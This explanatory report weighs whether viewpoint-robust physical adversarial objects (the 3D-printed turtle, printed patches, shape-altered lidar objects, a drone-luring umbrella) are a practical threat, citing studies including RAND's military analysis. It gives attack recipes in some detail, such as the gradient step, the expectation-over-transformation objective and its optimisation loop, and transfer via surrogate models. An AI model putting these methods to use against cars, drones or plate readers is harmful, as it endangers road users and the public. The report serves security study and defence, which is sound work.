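# Are viewpoint-robust 3D adversarial attacks a practical threat to deployed vision systems?

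## What a viewpoint-robust adversarial object is and what would make it a practical threat

A viewpoint-robust adversarial object is a physical object, such as a toy, a bottle or a car body, with a surface pattern or shape computed to make a computer vision model misread it from many distances and angles. An early example is a 3D-printed turtle from 2017. People recognise it as a turtle, but an image classifier labelled most photographs of it "rifle". Driver-assistance cameras, drones, number-plate readers and robots also rely on neural networks, so the turtle raised the security question of whether someone could use such an object to make a deployed machine do the wrong thing.

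### Why the first adversarial examples broke in front of a camera

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a probability for each label it has learned. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it, often by so little that a person wouldn't notice. Attackers usually find the alteration by computing the network's gradient, which shows in which direction to change each pixel to raise or lower the score of a chosen label. Engineers also use gradients to train networks, but they adjust the network's parameters, whereas an attacker leaves those fixed and adjusts the image.

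The simplest recipe, known as the fast method, takes a single step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $J$ measures the network's error on the true label, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The attack changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. Random noise of the same size increases the error far less, because its many small effects on the network's output mostly cancel out.

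At first researchers fed such images to the model as files. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered pictures on office paper, photographed them with a phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page, and ran the cropped photos through Inception v3, a widely used classifier. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that the model labelled correctly again after printing and photography. The rate was only 12.5% for the fast method at its strongest setting, but between 72% and 90% for a subtler method, which nudges the image in many small steps towards the label the model scores as least likely. The subtler patterns depended on exact relations between neighbouring pixels, and in separate simulated tests blur, noise and JPEG compression ruined most of them.

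Changing the viewpoint disrupts an adversarial pattern more than printing it on an office printer does. From further away, the object covers fewer pixels and fine detail averages out. From closer up, marks that once filled a single pixel spread over many. Turning the object squeezes the pattern along one axis and changes the shading. In each case the network receives different pixel values from those for which the attacker computed the gradient, and nothing in the method makes the pattern work on the new values. For this reason, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected early on, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that a moving camera defeats adversarial examples.

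### What the attacker knows and what the attacker wants

Computing a gradient requires access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the target model's parameters, while a black-box attacker does not but may still be able to submit images and see the model's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst-case adversary and calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. A successful white-box attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider could find and use it.

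An outside attacker usually builds the pattern on a surrogate model, one they have downloaded or trained themselves, before trying it on the real target. An attack that succeeds on a model other than the one used to build it is said to transfer. This happens because networks trained for similar tasks tend to learn similar boundaries between categories, so an image that crosses the boundary in one may cross it in another. Kurakin and colleagues showed some of their printouts to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app's labels changed too. This was a demonstration with several images, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

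Attackers also differ in their goals. A targeted attack on a classifier tries to produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label. Detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene, allow two more goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is absent. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) tested both over a range of distances and angles. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiding attack that uses stickers to keep a car's sign recognition system from detecting a stop sign, and an appearing attack that uses a poster the system mistakes for a real sign.

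### Expectation over transformation

The answer to the fragility problem came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, a paper that reached the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views instead of its effect on one image. With the limit on visible change written as a constraint, the objective is:

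$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

The original surface pattern is $x$ and the altered one is $x'$. Each $t$ is one way of viewing the object, with a particular rotation, distance, light level and amount of camera noise. The views are drawn from a distribution $T$, and $t(x')$ is the picture that reaches the model. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model gives to the attacker's label $y_t$ for that picture, $d$ measures how different two pictures look, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over views. The attacker chooses the pattern that makes this label as probable as possible across the whole range of views, while keeping the average visible change under a limit.

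The formula averages the logarithm of the probability rather than the probability itself, which heavily penalises a pattern for any view in which it fails outright. If the classifier assigns the attacker's label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from behind with one pattern, and 50% from both views with another, the average probabilities are equal. But the average logarithms are about −2.3 and −0.7, so optimisation favours the second pattern.

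The limit applies to the rendered pictures because what matters is how the object looks to an observer. To compute the attack, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty, subtracting $\lambda$ times the average colour difference from the quantity they maximised. They measured that difference in a colour space where distance roughly matches the difference people perceive.

The calculation then runs as a loop:

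1. The program samples a batch of views from $T$. For 3D objects Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 and reused up to 80% of each batch to save computing time, so that at least 8 views were new at every step.
2. It renders the object, wearing the current pattern, in each view. Once the pose and the light are fixed, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the surface pattern plus a constant. Rendering thus reduces to $Mx + b$, where $M$ records which part of the pattern lands where in the picture and $b$ is the background. A formula this simple lets the program trace the network's gradient back from the picture to the surface.
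3. It averages the gradients over the batch, which gives one direction of change for the whole pattern.
4. It moves the pattern a small step in that direction, cuts off any colour values outside the valid range, and starts again with fresh views.

A wider distribution makes all this harder, because one pattern has to work for every view in it. A change that helps from the left may hurt from the right, and the two gradients then largely cancel when averaged. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), who attacked a robot arm with a wrist-mounted camera in *Beyond the Patch*, point out that only coarse features survive at long range, while fine detail can be used close up. These aims conflict when the pattern is optimised for all distances at once, so they began with far views and worked inwards. Solid objects add another difficulty because, as *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration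 and Regularization* (2025) notes, the optimiser can adjust only the part of the surface visible in each view.

An attack that must work across a wider range of viewing conditions needs a more conspicuous pattern, succeeds less often, or both. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern needs less visible change to survive rotation of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on success in simulation. They altered the shapes of digital models using 5, 10 or 15 training views, then tested each on 20 unseen views from the same range. With 5 training views, the attack succeeded in 67% of the unseen views when the camera moved within a 15-degree arc and in 28% when the arc was 60 degrees. With 15 training views, those rates rose to 79% and 48%. EOT offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen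 distribution.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, the same classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used, with full white-box access, including its gradients. In simulation, they took ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and computed patterns for 20 randomly chosen wrong labels on each. Over 100 random poses per pattern, the classifier returned the attacker's label 83.4% of the time on average. Success rates varied widely (a standard deviation of 21.7 points), with a long tail of patterns that worked poorly.

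Then they had two objects made by a commercial colour 3D printing service. The printer reproduced colours badly and inconsistently, so they added random colour errors to the distribution of views, along with camera noise and brightness changes from half to double. They again chose the target labels at random, "rifle" for a turtle and "espresso" for a baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving the camera up and down. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

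| Object | Attacker's label | Photos given that label | Photos given another wrong label | Photos labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were closely related to the intended one. While the turtle's pattern was being optimized, the most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster".

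The experiment showed that a change of viewpoint is not in itself a protection, but it was a much narrower test of danger. The simulated objects could turn any way, but the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units away, a ratio of 1.2. A car that first detects a sign at 50 metres and passes close by it covers a far larger ratio. The percentages are frame-level success rates, meaning shares of single images, for two objects and one model whose parameters the attackers had. That model assigned a label to a whole image, and no machine acted on the result. Athalye and colleagues wrote that their results suggest adversarial objects are "a practical concern for real world systems", but they had shown only that such objects exist, which their critics had reason to doubt at the time.

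### Flat patches, patterned surfaces and altered shapes

Three kinds of physical object appear in this research, and a result for one does not carry over automatically to another.

An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern attached to an object or placed in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made the best-known one with a variant of EOT. They averaged over background pictures and positions as well as rotations and sizes, so the patch works in scenes its makers never saw, and they dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The paper advises readers who print the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. A flat print also appears at half its width when turned 60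 degrees away from the camera and disappears when edge-on, and no optimisation can change this.

A patterned 3D surface wraps around the object, so the camera sees some of the pattern from every side. Examples include the turtle, the mustard bottle that Lee and colleagues used to draw a simulated gripper away from the soup can it was supposed to reach, and the vehicle camouflage patterns in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). These surfaces are harder to make than a sticker, and the attacker has to cover a whole object or bring a patterned one.

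The third approach changes an object's shape and leaves its colour alone. Xiao and colleagues began with evenly coloured digital models of objects such as aeroplanes and chairs, and shifted points on their surfaces very slightly. In 99% of trials, people still picked the right category over the attacker's. Those objects existed only as renderings. Shape matters especially for vehicles that carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points, because a printed pattern does not directly change the geometry that lidar measures. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports 3D-printed objects with optimised shapes that misled a lidar system on a moving car. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) applies the idea to ordinary road objects such as traffic cones, on the reasoning that a change of shape alters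 the camera image and the lidar points at the same time.

This distinction matters because much of the testing on commercial products used patches or whole signs. A road sign is flat and drivers see it mostly from the front, so a patch may be all an attacker needs. But results with patches are a poor guide to what a fully patterned object could do against a drone circling a parked vehicle or a robot arm reaching around a bottle.

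### Five conditions for a practical threat

Researchers use "practical" to mean quite different things. For Athalye and colleagues, an attack was practical if the object kept its effect as the camera moved. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) was stricter. It required an attack on a number-plate reader to cost no more than $100, to need no access to the defender's equipment during the attack, and to be tested in varied light and at varied distances. But it assumed that the attacker already had the model's parameters and source code, and it tailored the attack to one vehicle, one plate and one reader. A fuller standard has five parts, and an attack that fails any of them is at most a partial threat.

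1. The effect holds across the real viewing range, that is, the distances, angles and lighting under which the deployed camera sees the object. The range has to come from the camera's actual use and not from the distribution the attacker found convenient. Liu and colleagues regard EOT and differentiable rendering (rendering through which a program can compute gradients) as relatively mature solutions to this problem. *AdvScene* (2026) still treats changes of viewpoint, light, distance, printing and sensor noise as the central challenge, and finds the way researchers evaluate it limited.

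2. The effect changes what the system does. A product seldom acts on one frame. It tracks objects over time, combines sensors, and plans. Some cars use spatial memorization, a design in which the car remembers a detected sign and its place until it has passed it. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the sign could register, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 90% of frames and the frames are independent: the chance of hiding it through 20 frames in a row is about 12%. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure may be far from that, which is why the test that counts is the system-level success rate, the share of trials in which the whole system does the wrong thing. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector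 fail more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. For cameras that watch people, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) likewise takes the whole surveillance pipeline as the thing to judge.

3. It works on a model the attacker cannot inspect. Makers of commercial systems rarely publish their models, so the attacker depends on transfer from a surrogate. Liu and colleagues call this the most critical hurdle to practical use, now that rendering has improved.

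4. It is worth choosing over simpler means. An adversarial object competes with a coat of paint, a stolen sign or a bag over the camera, and an attacker who wants a result has no reason to prefer the more ingenious method. NIST describes a revealing case from another field. Among 4,600 web page images that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, and the people behind them had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. None had used optimisation.

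5. It outlasts the defender's response. A maker can retrain the model, add a check or replace the software, and a pattern computed for the old parameters then has to transfer to the new ones. The defender's position is not comfortable either: NIST notes a long record of published defences that stronger attacks later broke, and the defences that have held up tend to cost accuracy or computing time. How long an object keeps working therefore depends on how often the product changes, and on how cheaply the attacker can make another.

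## Three answers to the question and the arguments behind them

Researchers disagree about how many of these conditions adversarial objects meet. Some think the threat is already practical, others think it is mostly academic, and others think it depends on the product and the setting. The same researchers sometimes produce evidence for different answers. Three of the four people who wrote an early sceptical paper went on to build working adversarial objects within five months, and one university laboratory has produced some of the best evidence on both sides.

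### The case that the threat is practical

Those who consider these attacks a practical threat argue that a well-made pattern still works when the viewpoint changes, which used to be the main physical obstacle. The pattern reaches the system through its camera, so the attacker does not need to break into a computer network. Once in place, the object can work unattended, and it can be reused against other systems. Products resemble openly available models closely enough for an attacker to develop the pattern at home. On this view, any system that acts on camera input is therefore exposed to people without much money.

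A week after Lu and colleagues published their objection about moving cameras, OpenAI (2017) replied in *Robust adversarial inputs* with images that kept fooling a classifier at varied scales and angles. OpenAI granted that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Inception v3 had classified one such picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but zooming in by a factor of 1.002 was enough to undo the error. The turtle followed a few months later, in October. The research group that made it, labsix (2017), said in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* that its objects fool networks "no matter how the objects are looked at". That overstates the result a little, since the classifier still recognised both objects in some of the photographs. Athalye and colleagues also stressed that they had needed only low-cost printing technology that anyone can buy.

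The Southwest Research Institute in Texas (SwRI, 2019) announced colourful patterns that make a detector miss an object, mislabel it or put it in the wrong place. Its engineers called the patterns "perception invariant" because they need not cover the whole object or face the camera squarely. In their hypothetical example, somebody disguises a pattern as an advertisement on the back of a stopped bus. A car's collision-avoidance system classifies the bus as a harmless shopping bag, and the car keeps moving. The attack needs no access to the car or its software, and the advertisement would still be there for the next car. The announcement describes no trial with a bus or a car and gives no success rate.

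In the drone work, unlike in that scenario, a machine moves in response to the pattern. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, studied drones that follow a chosen person without a pilot. These drones usually draw a box around the person in each frame and fly forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A pattern on an open umbrella makes the tracking network draw the box too small, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were walking away, until somebody can net it or it crashes. According to Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, the method worked on three commercial drones and needs no external signal or wireless link. Shaoyuan Xie, *FlyTrap*'s lead author, said that if taking control is that easy, people should reconsider flying such drones in public or for police work.

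The claim that an object works unattended applies to roadside patterns but not to the umbrella, which someone has to hold. The claim that it can be reused is better supported. Xie and colleagues designed a single pattern to work on people and backgrounds that were not in the videos used to make it, and they criticise earlier attacks on tracking for never demonstrating this in experiments.

The drone study first assumes that the attacker has the drone's tracking model, and argues that this is realistic because anyone can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. If that fails, the attacker can fall back on transfer, which means building the attack on a different model and relying on it to fool the target too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs made without access to the target model consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system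 in real driving. The number-plate study *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* instead defends the assumption of full knowledge as routine in security engineering, because a defence that depends on attackers not knowing a system's design fails once the design leaks.

Extracting a model from a product may be harder for an outsider than this suggests. Wang and colleagues, who tested commercial cars, wrote in a 2024 paper that nobody had an effective general way to reverse-engineer popular sign-recognition systems. Four of that paper's six authors also co-wrote the drone paper, which presents reverse engineering as more feasible. The two papers discuss different products, so both may be right.

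Holders of this view also explain why someone would use these attacks. Making a drone lose its target achieves little, because the operator can select the target again, but someone who captures the drone can keep it, study it or trace the pilot. The motive may even be respectable, since the person under the umbrella could be a stalker's victim. Drivers have a legal reason to put a pattern around a number plate rather than cover it. The police can stop a driver for covering the plate, but have little basis for doing so if the pattern breaks no clear law.

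### The case that it is mostly academic

Lu and colleagues applied their objection about moving cameras to a car approaching a stop sign. If an adversarial pattern fails in most frames, the controller can take a rolling majority vote across frames. Attacks are weaker at long range, so the vote will start with a run of correct answers, and the car will stop even if it misreads a few frames.

To test whether distance spoils a pattern, they photographed real stop signs from a car window with a phone and used three methods to compute adversarial versions of the images. They let each pixel change by up to 51 of 255 brightness levels, a deliberately strong attack. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were smaller than real signs, these distances represented a few metres on the road. For the YOLO detector, the destruction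 rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres for patterns made by the iterative method, and from 51% to 93% for those made by L-BFGS.

Greater distance sometimes helped the attacker. For patterns computed against a traffic-sign classifier instead of the detector, the fast method's destruction rate fell from 70% at the shorter distance to 22% at the longer one. These patterns were coarser, which helps at long range. So each pattern works best at a particular distance, which need not be close up.

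They also fixed poster-sized prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. Its one clear error was labelling a sign as a sports ball for two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes.

Lu and colleagues partly acknowledged the experiment's weaknesses. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints, so the patterns were counted as failing at a distance where the detector already missed most signs. The attack also targeted all of the detector's outputs instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score, and no pattern was optimised for more than one view. Lu and colleagues concluded only that existing methods did not work, and they asked whether anyone could build a pattern that fools a network from most views.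 If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry partly answered their own argument. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and a second standard detector, Faster R-CNN, although the changes had to be large. This refuted the claim that a moving camera is enough protection. The majority vote is a separate argument because it concerns how the car uses many frames, and a better pattern has to beat the vote as well.

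In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether a person with the stated goal would choose this method at all. This is a different kind of objection, because no improvement in the patterns can answer it. Some of the group had worked on physical attacks themselves. Gilmer had co-written *Adversarial Patch*, and Ian Goodfellow had worked on the first experiments with printed images.

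Their best-known example is again the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. All of these are easier than designing a subtle pattern, which takes time and expertise and may not transfer to the cars' software. A sign lying on the ground also defeats the detector every time, whatever the light, angle or distance, whereas a subtle pattern is hard to make work across all these conditions. Signs also blow down or go missing without an attacker, so designers of self-driving cars must make the car safe when it sees no sign. A car that copes with a missing sign should also cope with a hidden one.

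They treat other popular scenarios the same way. If a driver makes a plate reader fail, the photograph may just go to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better with a spray or fake mud that defeats both the software and the reviewer. Someone trying to get past a guarded face-recognition gate needs a disguise that fools the guard too, and patterned glasses don't do that.

Gilmer and colleagues aimed this criticism at papers on defences that assume the attacker may change an image only very slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. They easily found attackers working under looser rules, such as pirates who crop a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, spammers who hide text in pictures, and thieves who try to unlock a stolen phone. A conspicuous adversarial object belongs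 with these looser cases, so the criticism about tiny changes does not apply to it, but the comparison with simpler means does.

That comparison is strongest for attacks that hide an object a vandal can reach. It is weaker when the attacker wants the machine to do something specific, such as fly towards an umbrella, because knocking something over won't achieve that. A fallen sign is also obvious to passers-by. Goodfellow partly dissented within the paper itself, arguing that an error's importance for security also depends on how easily an attacker can find it, whether many models share it and whether it can be repeated at will. Adversarial objects are designed to have these properties, which a model's ordinary mistakes may lack.

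### RAND's military study

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, is the most thorough sceptical study. It examines whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide from the US Department of Defense, and concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic papers imply. It argues that the attacks require a lot of knowledge, that the means of delivering them are often infeasible, and that cheaper methods without any optimisation often work better.

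Zhang and colleagues built the study around an imagined near-future conflict. The US side, Blue, is looking for a valuable asset belonging to its enemy, Red. Blue has ordinary cameras, synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from reflected radar pulses, and equipment that intercepts communications. These collect more data than people can examine, so neural networks search each stream, another program combines their findings, and analysts check any reported detections. Red could camouflage the asset or flood Blue with decoys, but the study covered only camouflage, the equivalent of a hiding attack. It also required Red to change something physical rather than tamper with Blue's data, reasoning that an enemy already inside Blue's network could do worse things than alter pixels.

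#### How much the attacker needs to know

Their first experiment measured how much inside information helps Red. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast method under five assumptions about what Red knew. When Red didn't have the model, it trained a substitute, attacked that, and relied on the altered pictures also fooling the original.

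| What Red knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model, including its parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| The architecture and the training data | 63 points | 10% |
| The training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| The architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the table that attacks weaken as Red loses information, and so they advise the department to guard its models and data. The table does show that pattern, but the effect is small, which weakens the case for that advice. An attacker who knew nothing still did about 85% of the damage of one who knew everything. Both attacks left Blue's network close to useless, since blind guessing among ten equally common categories scores 10%. Zhang and colleagues call either result sufficient to "operationally disrupt Blue", and in a note they describe the advantage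 from inside knowledge as minor. Even a white-box attack that left no picture correctly labelled would have widened the accuracy gap between the two attacks to only 18 points.

They reply that not having Blue's training data costs Red money, because Red has to collect and label its own, and that pictures taken by Blue's sensors may be hard to match. They tested a mild version of this mismatch by blurring the data Red used for its stand-in model. Blue's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%, so keeping the data secret helped little in this test.

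Taken at face value, the gap between 65 and 55 points is evidence against the claim that attackers need a great deal of knowledge, but a toy model can't settle the matter for either side. Red could alter every pixel of the picture digitally, which is impossible with a physical object. The network only had to give one label to a small picture of one object, so Red didn't have to deal with changes in distance or angle. CIFAR-10 is also so uniform, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that Red's surrogate may have turned out much like Blue's model whatever Red knew. Each of these conditions makes an attacker working blind look more effective, and none of them holds for a commercial product, which has unknown training data and further software around the network. The result shows that transfer can be easy when two models are trained on similar data, but it provides no estimate of how often a surrogate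 will resemble a real product.

#### The flights over the Jeep

For the second experiment, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached flat printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches targeted three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. This time the team gave Red complete knowledge of the models and used Athalye and colleagues' approach to make a patch robust to changes of scale.

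Pasting the patches digitally into existing images reduced detection to nearly zero for all three models. The attack was much weaker outdoors. From a height of about 100 feet, the patches disrupted the detectors, which in the published examples split the Jeep into two objects. Above roughly that height, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The test's numbers are hard to use. None of the detectors had a category for a Jeep, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. For the flights, Zhang and colleagues report sample frames and a height limit but no success rate. Still, the drop from near-total success on the computer to a partial effect at close range is a serious warning about simulated results. Red knew everything about the models, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. RAND's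 best evidence concerns optics, and it would hold even if attackers had full access to every military model.

They extrapolate from the height limit to real surveillance aircraft, which may fly at 25,000 feet and look at a target up to 250 kilometres away. They argue that at such ranges Red would have to paint patches at least the size of football fields, which rules out moving vehicles. Whether this holds depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers, and a long lens can make a distant vehicle as large in the picture as a near one. A camera that shows the Jeep in fine detail also shows a patch on it in fine detail. The argument is strongest for a detector that can recognise a vehicle from a handful of pixels, which leave no room for a pattern. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Blue build such a detector if it lacks the resources for separate models at several scales.

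They also calculate that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still find it every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a good program to reconstruct its path. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But Lu and colleagues had observed in 2017 that a detector's ordinary mistakes are quite random, whereas adversarial effects are "quite consistent" when the setting stays the same. If so, the patch's failures may cluster when the vehicle turns or the light changes, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds before then.

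#### Radar, sound and the combined system

The radar test ran entirely in simulation. Zhang and colleagues added the bright reflection of a one-foot metal corner reflector to radar images of military vehicles and measured a detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds and correctly names objects. Reflectors centred on the vehicles cut the score from 57 to 32, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56. The team also judged reflectors a poor way to hide vehicles because they show up as bright spots that draw attention.

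RAND compared an optimised attack with cruder ways of distorting intercepted speech. A program that identifies speakers got 82% of Mandarin recordings right. The optimised attack lowered this to 70%, reducing the volume to 75%, adding static to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate to 32%. Two of the three simpler methods therefore worked better than the optimised attack in the study's only measured comparison of the two approaches. The comparison was uneven, though, because the optimised attack was built to make software transcribe the wrong words, and RAND used it against software that recognises voices. The result also does not bear directly on cameras, for which RAND compared adversarial and simpler methods by judgement rather than measurement.

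RAND's last argument is that Red would have to fool three sensors at once. A printed patch doesn't affect radar or radio intercepts. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as automatic protection. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 despite having cameras, radar and lidar. No attacker was involved, but in the 5.6 seconds before the crash the car's software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Extra sensors help only if the software that combines them handles disagreement well.

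RAND's study therefore gives strong support to the claim that flat patches are a bad way to hide a vehicle from high-altitude surveillance with several sensors and human analysts, but not to the broader claim that adversarial objects are impractical. The study leaves out decoys, so it has no bearing on appearing attacks. The patches did disturb the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), and the drones in *FlyTrap* follow people from closer than that, within 20 metres.

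Later writers have repeated the general verdict more often than its limits. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from the US government research centre Sandia National Laboratories, cites RAND in support of the view that academic attacks may fail in real situations. It says that hacking the software around a model is often more practical than computing an adversarial input, provided the attacker already has access to the computers. Someone in the street with a printed object usually lacks that access, and the case for a practical threat began with this kind of attacker.

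### The case that it depends on the product and the setting

The third view is that the threat can only be judged by testing an attack on a particular product. The software that links the camera to the machine's behaviour differs between makers, and outsiders can't see it. A pattern may defeat one design and have no effect on another, so a laboratory result doesn't establish whether deployed systems in general are vulnerable.

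Wang and colleagues reached this view by testing published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks achieved 100% success against one function, but 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method, surrogate and vehicle showed no effect, so an average would not accurately describe any of the cars. The researchers traced part of this pattern to spatial memorization, which makes a sign hard to hide once the car has detected it. Nobody could have predicted this effect from the neural network alone, and the published attacks had not accounted for it.

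The drone results fit the same reasoning, although they were presented as a warning. When a drone judges distance from the size of a bounding box, an error in the box directly changes how the drone moves, whereas a car that remembers signs does not respond to each frame in that way. Because the two teams overlap, this contrast is hard to attribute to researchers wanting a particular answer.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar position from a policy perspective in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, which summarised a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. They found that attacks on AI systems had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real attackers, and they expected the number of attacks to grow. They thought attacks were most likely where defeating a model brings a clear financial or strategic gain. Some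 organisations, they noted, continually retrain their models or adapt them to each device, so an attack on one version may not work on another. Andrew Lohn, one of the workshop's organisers, also co-authored the RAND study.

"It depends" is an informative answer here because it comes with specific things to check: whether one wrong frame can trigger an action, whether the machine remembers earlier detections, how close the camera comes, and how much the attacker stands to gain. But the answer is hard to apply in practice because makers seldom publish such details. Wang and colleagues did not reveal which car models they had tested, and owners of these products have no way to find out whether theirs are vulnerable.

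### Which conditions are in dispute

| Condition | Threat is practical | Mostly academic | Depends on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds across the real viewing range | Yes, since patterns can be optimised for many views | Doubtful at long range, as in RAND's flights | Depends on how close the camera comes |
| Changes what the system does | Yes, where the machine acts directly on the image | Frame voting, other sensors and human review absorb the error | Depends on design, such as spatial memorization |
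| Works on a model the attacker cannot inspect | Yes, by transfer, or by buying and dismantling the product | RAND says knowledge is a barrier, though its own toy test points the other way | Varies between cars, and between functions of one car |
| Worth choosing over simpler means | Yes, where the object is legal or achieves something cruder methods can't | Rarely, according to Gilmer and colleagues and RAND | Depends on what the attacker gains |
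| Outlasts the defender's response | Its holders argue this least | No, once the defender finds the pattern and retrains | Depends on how often the model changes |

Everyone now accepts that some patterns still work when the camera moves, so the early dispute over viewpoint has narrowed to how far away the camera can be. The sharpest remaining disagreement is over whether an attacker would choose this method over others, because RAND and Gilmer et al. would still doubt this even if every other condition were met.

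The dispute over hidden models arises partly because the researchers are asking different questions. The number-plate researchers assume a fully informed attacker because they are asking what a system should withstand, as a manufacturer might when deciding whether to fix a weakness. Zhang and colleagues consider how hard it is to get that information because they want to know what an enemy is likely to attempt. An army deciding where to spend its money has reason to ask the same thing.

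## Which deployed systems are exposed

Deployed systems differ in how exposed they are, even before anyone designs a pattern to attack them. A pattern has to work from a much wider range of viewpoints when a robot turns an object over than when a car drives past it. A misreading also matters more in a driverless car than in a system whose output an officer checks.

### What makes a deployment exposed

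Exposure to 3D attacks depends a lot on who controls the viewing angle. If a camera always sees the object from about the same side, or the attacker can turn the object towards the camera, the attacker has an easier task because they can optimise for one side alone. A wider range of possible views makes the attack less reliable, as in the simulations by Xiao and colleagues.

A long time in view makes hiding attacks harder, because they have to keep working, but makes appearing attacks easier, because they need to work only once. If frames were independent, an appearing attack that works with probability $p$ in each frame would work at least once in $n$ frames with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At 5% per frame, that is 64% over 20 frames.

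Other sensors or people may check the result. A person who reviews alarms can catch a false one, but not an object the system missed, because a missed object raises no alarm. Human review therefore protects much better against appearing attacks than against hiding attacks, unless the reviewer watches everything the camera sees.

Exposure also depends on how much harm a single error causes and whether the attacker can test the object in advance. An attacker who can buy the product can keep testing patterns at home until one works, but without that access may get only one attempt. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for attacking models that interpret physical scenes, uses the harder, single-attempt case as its standard test. The attacker prepares each input once, using surrogate models or other tools, and then tries it on the target without repeated queries.

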